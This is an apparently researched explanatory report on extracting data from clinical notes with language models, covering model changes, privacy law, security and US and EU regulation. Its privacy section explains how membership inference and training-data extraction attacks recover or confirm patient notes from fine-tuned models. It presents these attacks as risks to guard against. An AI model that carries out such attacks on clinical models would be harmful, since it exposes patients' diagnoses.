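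Finally, the hospital has to decide when to extract old records again. If those records keep the old model's output, a change of model can look like a change in patients' health. For example, if 5% of patients have a condition every year and a new model raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90, the rate recorded in the registry rises by one eighth, from 4.0% to 4.5% (ignoring false positives), even though the true rate hasn't changed.

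The hospital can run the new model on a random sample of old notes and compare the results with the stored entries, which works even after the vendor has retired the old model. It would then reprocess all the old notes if the recorded rates move by more than a preset limit or if the definition of a concept has changed. Reprocessing a million notes costs about $8,000 at the same price, or half as much in batches. The software should not overwrite entries that people have corrected, and it should keep the replaced entries so that researchers can reproduce earlier analyses.

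### How far open-weight models close the gap

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by running an open-weight general model on its own machines instead of renting one. The hospital holds the model file, so no vendor can retire, replace or withdraw it. It can also control how inputs are batched, which makes exact repetition possible. Fine-tuning a hosted model does not offer the same protection. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 together with the base model on 14 January 2027, while Microsoft plans to keep its own customers' versions running until October 2027.

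This argument is largely right about control, but the hospital may lose accuracy. In the multiple sclerosis study, the local Llama 3.1 8B had a macro-average F1 of 0.69, against 0.80 for GPT-5.2, and a precision of 0.60, against 0.73. That model is small and dates from 2024. Larger open-weight models matched the hosted ones in the benchmark of 46 models, but they need more expensive hardware and staff to run it. Those staff must also control changes to the surrounding software, because a new GPU, a new version of the program that runs the model or a different compression format can alter its answers.

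The two approaches still differ in other ways when an organization owns the weights. An open-weight general model still needs the string check on its quotations, but when a new drug comes into use, staff can add its name to the prompt and rerun the regression test the same day.

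## Patient privacy and where the text is processed

Where an extractor runs determines who handles patients' notes and which contracts the hospital needs. A fine-tuned encoder usually runs inside the hospital, while the strongest general models run on a vendor's machines. US and EU law allow both, under different conditions.

### Four set-ups

| Set-up | Who can reach the text | What stays in storage | Contracts |
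|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder in the hospital | Hospital staff and any maintenance contractor | Entries, logs, annotated notes, and weights trained on them | One with any contractor who can reach the notes |
| Open-weight general model in the hospital | The same people | Entries, logs, and prompts with any real examples | The same, plus the model's licence |
| General model in the hospital's own cloud account | Also the cloud provider's systems, and its staff if they review requests | Also anything the provider keeps | A business associate agreement (US) or processor contract (EU), plus retention terms |
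| Vendor's public service | The vendor, and possibly its reviewers | Whatever the vendor's terms allow | Usually only the standard terms, so no patient notes |

In the third set-up, the hospital reaches the model through a service such as Microsoft's Foundry or Amazon Bedrock. The note travels encrypted, but the provider's machine must decrypt it before an ordinary model can process it. This row also includes a vendor's business interface with suitable contracts. The fourth row covers, for example, a doctor who pastes a letter into a free chatbot.

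The same brand of model can fall into either of the last two rows. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, bars users of its medical school's ChatGPT service from entering protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable health data. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* permits such information in approved tools, including the university's own Enterprise GPT. Staff therefore need to know which services their hospital has approved, because they can't tell from the model's name.

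### HIPAA in late 2026

Under HIPAA, a company that handles protected health information for a hospital is a business associate and must sign a business associate agreement. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this rule even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key, so it also covers a company that runs a model on readable notes.

The agreement limits what the company may do with the notes. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* also require the company to bind any subcontractor with access to the notes to the same restrictions. If a cloud provider passes requests to the model's developer, the hospital should check that these agreements cover every company in the chain. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises hospitals to set terms on retention and reuse, and to keep patient information out of the training of general-purpose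 models.

HIPAA's rules don't apply to clinical notes once patients' identities have been removed. HHS accepts two methods for doing this. Under expert determination, a qualified person documents that the risk of identification is very small. Under safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know that the remaining text could identify someone. The identifiers include names, most places smaller than a state, all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89.

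Safe harbor applies to free text as well as to labelled fields. In an HHS example, a hospital must remove a note's description of the patient as executive vice president of the state university. The hospital may keep a stray "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address. Software that finds identifiers misses some of them, and SHIELD's student model missed 12%. A registry that needs the exact date of diagnosis can't get it from a safe-harbor note.

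A vendor may de-identify a hospital's notes only if its agreement with the hospital allows this. This permission matters because the Privacy Rule does not restrict what anyone does with the notes once they are de-identified.

HHS has proposed stricter HIPAA security rules but has pushed back the planned final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The EHR Association objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The existing Security Rule applies until HHS finishes. Separate changes to the Privacy Rule take effect on 19 January 2027 and concern patients' access to their records and the sharing of records to coordinate care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department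 of Health and Human Services* (2026).

### GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as medical care under professional secrecy or research with safeguards. The hospital is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, and an outside model provider is its processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the hospital's documented instructions, gets permission before using subcontractors, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends.

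Hospitals must also assess the risks before processing health data on a large scale, and need a legal basis for any transfer outside the EU. Member states can add their own conditions. France, for example, requires companies that host health records to be certified.

Under the GDPR, a note is anonymous only if no one could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use, whereas HIPAA's safe harbor relies on a list of identifiers. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the notes remain personal data in its hands, so notes that meet the safe harbor standard may still fall under the GDPR.

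### Zero retention and the MIMIC notes

Under zero-retention terms, a vendor doesn't keep prompts or answers after returning the result. A business associate agreement does not by itself guarantee this. Zero retention can also conflict with features that lower costs, since prompt caching stores data temporarily and batch processing holds requests until they run. A hospital should get written confirmation that zero retention covers each feature it uses.

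Researchers who use the MIMIC notes must follow terms stricter than HIPAA's. The notes are de-identified, but PhysioNet, the platform that distributes them, licenses them only to approved researchers. These researchers may not share access with anyone and may use the notes only for scientific research, which may rule out using a MIMIC-trained extractor in a hospital's routine work.

PhysioNet's position on outside models has become more cautious. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, with human review switched off. *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) endorses no service and strongly recommends local models. It repeats that the data use agreement prohibits sending the notes through outside interfaces, but sets conditions of zero retention, no training on the data and no human review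 for researchers who use cloud services anyway. It also tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot verify.

The notice does not explain how a prohibited transfer becomes acceptable under those conditions, so a cautious researcher would ask PhysioNet or run the model locally. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) contains no newer notice up to 7 November. Researchers do use hosted models. For example, Dalmia and colleagues report following zero-retention protocols when they tested models such as GPT-5.2 on MIMIC-III discharge summaries.

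### What trained weights can reveal

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model can't memorise a note from a prompt. Few-shot examples taken from real notes still pose a privacy risk, because every request contains them. Developers can avoid this risk by inventing the examples.

Models fine-tuned or pretrained on clinical notes can retain traces of those notes in their weights. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has all or part of a note and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the attacker can compare the model's probabilities for the note with those of a similar model that wasn't trained on it. A successful attack can reveal a diagnosis. For example, if a hospital trained an extractor only on notes from its HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's note was in the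 training set shows that the patient attended the clinic.

Training-data extraction goes further, because the attacker recovers text they did not already have, for example by giving the model the beginning of a note and letting it continue.

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested whether an encoder reveals patient data from its training notes. They put invented patient names into MIMIC-III notes, pretrained BERT on the result, and tried to recover which conditions belonged to which name. Simple methods recovered nothing meaningful, though the researchers warned that more sophisticated attacks might. A fine-tuned tagger exposes even less to an outsider, since it returns only labels for text the outsider supplies. Someone who steals the weights can examine the model more closely.

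In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021), Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu attacked BERT and GPT-2 models trained on clinical text and measured privacy leakage of up to 7%, where 0 means the attack did no better than guessing. Encoders leaked less than generative models, and small models leaked less than large ones. The closest evidence for current models is a test by Li and colleagues using truncated MIMIC radiology reports, which was inconclusive.

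None of these experiments tested attacks on an extractor fine-tuned on a few hundred local notes. Such a model trains on far less text but may go through it many times, and repetition encourages memorisation. What a generative extractor might memorise also depends on how developers calculate the training error. If they use the whole example, the model learns to write the note as well as the answer. If they use only the answer, it mainly learns to write the extracted list, which still quotes patients' text.

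It is therefore prudent to protect a model's weights as carefully as the notes it was trained on. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. The European Data Protection Board took a similar view in December 2024, stating that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

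### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one example, and M the training procedure. For every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a note was in the training set, examining the model can raise that confidence to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. That is 73% when ε is 1 and 99.97% when ε is 8. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

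To get this guarantee, developers change the training step. They calculate the change each example would make to the weights, shrink any change larger than a fixed size, add the changes together, and add random noise before updating the weights. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, as well as patterns that appear in only a few examples.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured what this costs in accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a generative model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on given topics, and used another model to check the claims:

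| Training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.4% | 53.6% |

On the AI topics, which were mostly new to the model, private training removed nearly all the benefit at ε = 16 and all of it at ε = 8. A fact had to recur several times in the training text before the model learned it. For an extractor, the likely equivalent of a fact that seldom recurs is a rare label, which is already the hardest kind to learn. But tagging a note differs from writing an article, so the loss may not be the same size. Jagannatha and colleagues were more optimistic about clinical text, reporting that privately trained models could still benefit from it while leaking little.

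Private training needs large datasets, which is why Ramesh and colleagues mixed their few hundred test articles with 20,000 others. A hospital with 400 annotated notes has far too few. The protection also covers only one training example at a time, which in their experiment was a 512-token passage. An average MIMIC-IV discharge summary fills at least five such passages, so an ε of 8 could weaken to 40 for the whole summary, which guarantees almost nothing. To protect patients, a hospital has to count all of a patient's notes as one example, which requires more noise.

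### Labels made by a model

Silver labels can reduce or increase the exposure of patient notes, depending on the alternative. SHIELD's approach sends far fewer notes to an outside model than running Gemini on Stanford's whole archive would, but more than if people or a local teacher model had labelled the notes. In Weng and colleagues' tests, an open-weight teacher worked about as well as a hosted one.

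Silver labels also make it easier to train on thousands of patients' notes instead of hundreds, so more patients' text affects the model's weights. Training on synthetic notes reduces the use of real patient text, but Frydman-Gani and colleagues' model was somewhat less accurate when trained on them, and even the synthetic notes contained phrases from real records.

### How well small local models extract

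Chuang and colleagues kept every step of their work on dental notes inside the institution, including the writing of prompts. Automatic methods for improving prompts often send examples to a large hosted model. Here, each local model wrote 20 candidate prompts per concept, revised them for up to five rounds, and kept the best few. The team then fine-tuned the models on the same 200 annotated notes that had guided the prompts, and tested them on 1,000 others. These are the micro-average results for the best model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights:

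| Stage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own prompts | 0.798 | 0.762 | 0.780 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.616 | 0.895 | 0.730 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.948 | 0.794 | 0.864 |

Fine-tuning alone made the model extract too much. Preference optimisation then trained it to prefer the annotators' answer over its own wrong answer to the same sentence. The method isn't reliable for every model. The score of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights fell from 0.604 to 0.020 at this stage because it extracted almost nothing.

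The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it was at least 80% similar to the reference, under a measure that treats "pain" as a full match for "chest pain". Chuang and colleagues also didn't test a hosted model, so their results don't show how much accuracy a dental school would lose by using only local models. In the multiple sclerosis study, a small local model did clearly worse than GPT-5.2.

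The study offers a low-effort way to choose a local model. Ranking the models by their scores on held-out sentences from the 200 annotated notes gave nearly the same order as the 1,000-note test, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.82. The correlation was 0.64 when the models were ranked by a popular general-knowledge benchmark.

### Whether local processing is safer

HIPAA and the GDPR both permit outside processing under contract, so when Chuang and colleagues write that clinical text "cannot leave the institution", they are describing a policy that each institution chooses. Elvas and Carvalho argue, more defensibly, that moving notes to a cloud may weaken access control and privacy. Each additional company that handles the notes can suffer a breach, keep text longer than it promised, or change its terms. Vendors that serve many institutions are also attractive targets. The 2024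 attack on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, exposed data on about 190 million people.

Processing the text locally removes the risks of sending it to an outside company, but the hospital's own security risks remain. Attackers regularly break into hospital networks, and a new GPU server adds another machine to patch and another copy of the notes, often in log files that staff forget to delete. Running the extraction on a laptop adds the risk of theft, though the loss is not a reportable breach if the laptop's encryption meets HHS's standard and the thief doesn't get the key.

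Outsourcing the processing doesn't remove the hospital's duties. HHS lets a hospital and its cloud provider divide the security work in writing, but the provider is not responsible for failures caused solely by the hospital. For example, if the hospital manages the logins and leaves a former employee's account open, the notes are at risk even in a well-run data centre.

Whether local or cloud processing is safer depends largely on where the notes already are. If the hospital keeps its records on its own well-maintained servers, a local extractor adds no outside party and little new risk. If a cloud provider already hosts the records, running a model in the same account may add less risk than copying the notes to a server that one engineer looks after part-time. A small clinic without security staff is probably safer with the cloud account if the agreement and retention terms are in place.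 Local processing is the safer choice for a hospital that can secure its own machines, and a fine-tuned encoder is the easiest model to run there.

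## Regulation of clinical extraction software

Privacy rules depend on who handles the notes, but device and AI rules depend mainly on the extractor's intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and infers that intent from labels, advertising and other evidence. EU law uses the term "intended purpose" and defines it by the label, instructions and sales material.

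One extractor can fall under several sets of rules. For example, a hospital might extract the problems, drugs and test results in each note and use them to fill a research registry, propose billing codes for a coder to approve, and send alerts to clinicians. One alert might warn that a patient who takes metformin is due for a scan with contrast dye, and another that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

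| Use | US device law | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research registry | Not a device | Not a device | Not high-risk |
| Billing codes | Not a device | Not a device | Normally not high-risk |
| Metformin warning | Not a device if it meets four criteria | Device, class IIa or higher | High-risk, with duties from August 2028 |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device, probably class IIb or III | High-risk, with duties from August 2028 |

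The table does not include model type, which affects how easily a tool's use can change. A fine-tuned encoder has a fixed list of labels, so a new purpose often requires retraining. With a general model, one employee can turn a registry tool into an alert by editing the prompt. A hospital should therefore record the approved use of each prompt next to its version number.

### Administrative software in the United States

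The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One is software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including billing, information about patient populations and population health management (text reproduced in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060*, 2019). FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, classes such software as "likely not a device". A university that runs a registry is not a health care facility, but its extraction software is still outside device law if nobody intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

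The Act also excludes electronic patient record software that only stores, transfers, displays or reformats what a paper chart would contain, but not software that interprets records for diagnosis or treatment. Copying "Metformin 500 mg BID" into a medication list is close to reformatting. Adding "anaemia" to the problem list because the haemoglobin is 7.9 is an interpretation that a doctor may act on. Extractors that return implied concepts, which are usually general models, are therefore more likely to need the separate exemption for clinical decision support.

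### The exemption for clinical decision support

Software must meet all four Cures Act criteria to qualify for this exemption. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation of the criteria, which does not bind courts or developers. This version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January, and FDA still listed it as final in September.

1. **The software does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment.** Text normally passes, because FDA treats radiology reports, discharge summaries and single test results as medical information. Repeated measurements can fail. FDA's examples of devices include software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours.
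2. **It displays, analyses or prints medical information.** An extractor does this by design.
3. **It gives health professionals recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.** Software that advises patients or their families fails.
4. **It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.** The professional should not have to rely mainly on the software.

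The metformin warning can be exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion, because FDA lists notices about drug interactions and contraindications among its examples of exempt software.

The sepsis alert fails the third and fourth criteria, even if it uses only text. The FDA lists sepsis and stroke alarms as devices, along with software that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs a transfer. It reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for an urgent recommendation, and that people rely too readily on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. An alert is therefore not exempt just because a doctor reads it.

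FDA recommends that developers address the fourth criterion with a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, so that professionals can judge whether the software suits their patients. Developers who fine-tune an extractor can describe the notes they trained it on, but those who prompt a vendor's model usually know little about its training data and can describe only their test notes. FDA does not require a particular method, so good local test results may compensate for the missing information, but the guidance does not settle whether they do.

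FDA expects developers to give professionals detailed information about how their software reaches a recommendation. In one of its examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and described its purpose and users. FDA still calls it a device because professionals cannot find out which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

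Quoting the source sentence for each entry partly addresses that objection. Omissions are harder to deal with, because the FDA wants the output to flag missing inputs and an extractor cannot flag a drug it has overlooked.

The January guidance also relaxed FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. FDA can change this enforcement policy without new legislation. If a product combines exempt and device functions, as the example extractor does, FDA reviews the device function and can consider how the exempt functions affect it.

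### Changes to an authorised device

Most AI devices that FDA has authorised analyse images. Sepsis ImmunoScore, which FDA authorised in April 2024, is a useful comparison for the sepsis alert. It calculates risk from laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data, so it does not depend on extracting facts from notes. A developer whose alert depends on such extraction would need evidence about both the extraction and the alert.

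The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and if FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without another submission. FDA's guidance for AI devices recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

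Such a plan suits a fine-tuned extractor well. The manufacturer could commit to retraining it once a year on newly annotated notes, with the same labels, and to releasing the new version only if its recall and precision stay above stated minimums on a new test set.

A prompted system is harder to fit into this framework. The manufacturer can plan for edits to the prompt, but it cannot describe a hosted model that the vendor has not yet released. The FDA might accept a plan to replace one model with another under a strict test protocol, or it might require a new submission. An open-weight model avoids this problem.

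### Registry data as evidence

The registry falls outside device law, but FDA's expectations apply if a drug company uses its data to support an application. In its July 2024 guidance on health records and insurance claims, FDA recognises that AI can extract data from free text but endorses no particular technology. It asks the company to specify in its study protocol the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised its development, and the validation results.

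A company with a fine-tuned extractor can answer each point from its own records. A company using a hosted general model can provide the prompt, model version and validation results, but has to rely on the vendor for information about the training data. A registry that might later support a drug application should keep these details from the start, because the vendor may have retired the model by the time anyone asks for them. The guidance is not binding, and companies can propose other approaches.

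### Certified health-record software

US hospitals need certified electronic health record systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. The federal health-technology office revised the certification rules to cover "decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). These include predictive decision support, meaning models that learn from training data and produce outputs, such as classifications, to support decisions. An extractor that supplies data for alerts could qualify.

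The duty falls on the record-system developer that supplies the tool as part of its certified product, so the duty does not cover a separate registry extractor. The developer must give users detailed information about the tool, often called a model card, including its purpose, training data, validation results and update schedule. A developer that fine-tuned its own extractor has this information, but one that prompts another company's model may have to ask that company for it.

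ASTP/ONC's proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would remove this requirement entirely, but the rule was still only proposed in August 2026. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, Drummond Group advises developers to keep their model cards until the change is final. Drummond certifies such products, so its advice probably reflects what its own assessors will check.

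### EU device law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, contains no exemption like the US one for decision support. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in class IIa or higher must be examined by a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

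In the United States, software that warns about metformin can fall outside device law because a doctor can check the basis for the warning. In the EU, the same software is a medical device because a doctor uses the warning to make a decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, under the previous device law, that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

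Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, software intended only for registers or epidemiological studies is not a medical device because it does not serve individual patients. The guidance treats billing functions in hospital systems the same way.

A hospital that builds an alert for its own patients may not need a notified body. The Regulation lets health institutions make devices for internal use if the devices meet the general safety requirements and the institution works under a quality management system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Under this exemption, a hospital cannot transfer its extractor to another legal entity, such as a neighbouring trust. The exemption covers both encoders and prompted models, and the hospital must document the design of either.

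### High-risk duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for health care. The metformin warning and the sepsis alert are high-risk as devices. An alert built in-house may not be high-risk, because no notified body has to assess it. A billing extractor would not normally be high-risk, but it would be if, for example, a public insurer used it to decide who is eligible for care.

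The EU AI Act exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption would suit many extractors, but it does not cover medical devices or systems that profile people, which can include evaluating their health.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that lawmakers took machinery out of this regime but left medical devices in. For every AI system, including the registry extractor, organisations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

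The high-risk duties affect the two approaches differently:

| Duty | Fine-tuned extractor | Prompted general model |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended purpose | The label list limits it | The instructions must exclude uses that the model could easily perform |
| Use data of adequate quality | Covers training, validation and test notes | Clearly covers test notes, while the vendor holds the training data |
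| Keep technical documentation | Annotation guideline, training method and test results | Prompt, schema, model version and the vendor's information |
| Reassess after a substantial change | Retraining may count | A new prompt or a replacement model may count |
| Allow human oversight | Reviewers get the exact position of each mention | Software first has to locate the model's quotations |

It is unclear how the data rule applies to prompted systems. The amended Act applies the quality criteria only to test data if a system's development does not involve training a model. A hospital that writes a prompt does no training itself, but it uses a model that the vendor trained. A reading that ignores the vendor's training would favour prompting, but regulators may not accept it. For both prompted and fine-tuned systems, the Act allows a provider to plan changes in advance so that they do not count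 as substantial modifications, much like the FDA's change control plans.

European Union lawmakers also kept the ordinary device assessment as the way to check compliance with these duties, so manufacturers do not need a separate procedure. The Commission must adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 that limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

Products on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An encoder with fixed weights could remain exempt for years. A product built on a hosted model may have to switch models when the vendor retires the old one, and a regulator could treat that as a significant design change.

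These requirements could change again under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device rules and their link to the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the proposal would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. It is not yet law, so manufacturers still have to plan for August 2028.

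### When a hospital becomes the legal provider

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems. Fine-tuning rarely makes a hospital the provider of a model, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require the fine-tuning to use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the hospital cannot find out how much computation the original training used, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

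The fine-tuning runs described earlier fall far below the fallback threshold. Hu and colleagues' longest run took 273.5 GPU-hours. Even at the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second throughout, it would have used about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but a hospital fine-tuning a model on a few hundred annotated notes would be well below the threshold.

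An organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, even if it is the only user. A company or hospital also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk, which it can do with a prompt and no fine-tuning. For example, a supplier that connects a general chatbot to patient records and sells the result as a sepsis alert takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

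If a hospital buys a finished high-risk product, such as a certified alert, and fine-tunes it on its own notes, the change may count as a substantial modification and make the hospital the provider in place of the manufacturer. Device law has a similar rule for changes that could affect a product's compliance. The hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer to retrain the product or to include retraining among its pre-planned changes.

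When responsibility moves to a new provider, the original provider has to share documentation, known limitations and technical access with it. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a hospital should read the vendor's terms before building an alert.

The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its AI model. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model usually has no agreement with the model's developer beyond the licence, and it is unclear whether a licence would satisfy the rule.

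### Enforcement and liability

Regulators can act against extraction software even if it is not a medical device. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patient records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. Vendors of zero-shot or fine-tuned extractors face the same risk if they advertise an accuracy that their tests do not support.

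Billing carries larger financial risks. The US False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. In December 2024 the insurer Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million, without a finding of liability, to settle allegations that a subsidiary had searched patients' records for extra diagnoses and submitted unsupported codes. A hospital that measured its extractor's precision at 0.6 and then billed from the output without review would struggle to argue that the errors were honest mistakes.

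When an alert harms a patient, US courts would usually consider whether the doctor and the hospital took reasonable care, and whether the product was defective. There appear to be few rulings on errors in clinical text extraction, so it is unclear how a court would divide the blame between a model vendor and the company that wrote the prompt.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured patients will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer, so a supplier that retrains another company's extractor could be liable for harm caused by defects in the retrained version.

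### Whether the rules are too heavy or too light

Critics who find the rules too burdensome have already influenced US policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes objections that FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions that were not in the statute and held back useful software. The chairman of the Senate health committee was among those who objected.

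Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA's commissioner presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". They add that FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The health-technology office makes a similar case against model cards. It argues that nobody has demonstrated their clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

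These complaints are weak for back-office extraction, because registry and billing tools are already outside device law in both the EU and the United States. They are stronger for simple drug warnings in the EU, where a small supplier needs a notified body and, from 2028, must also meet the AI Act's duties. The United States may exempt the same function. EU lawmakers acknowledged that late standards had made compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than they expected.

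Others think the rules leave too much unchecked. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post, accepts the principle behind FDA's exemption but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that clinicians tend to trust automated advice. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes model cards as among the few federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care. Removing them would matter most for prompted systems, because a hospital has few other ways to learn what a supplier built on another company's model.

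The strongest argument for more oversight is that data extracted for one purpose may be reused for another. For example, a billing extractor might code a father's heart attack as the patient's, and the record system might copy the code to the patient's problem list. An alert program could use that entry years later, although no regulator has assessed the extractor for that purpose. A hospital can reduce this risk itself by labelling every extracted entry with its source and approved use, and by keeping unreviewed entries out of clinical software.
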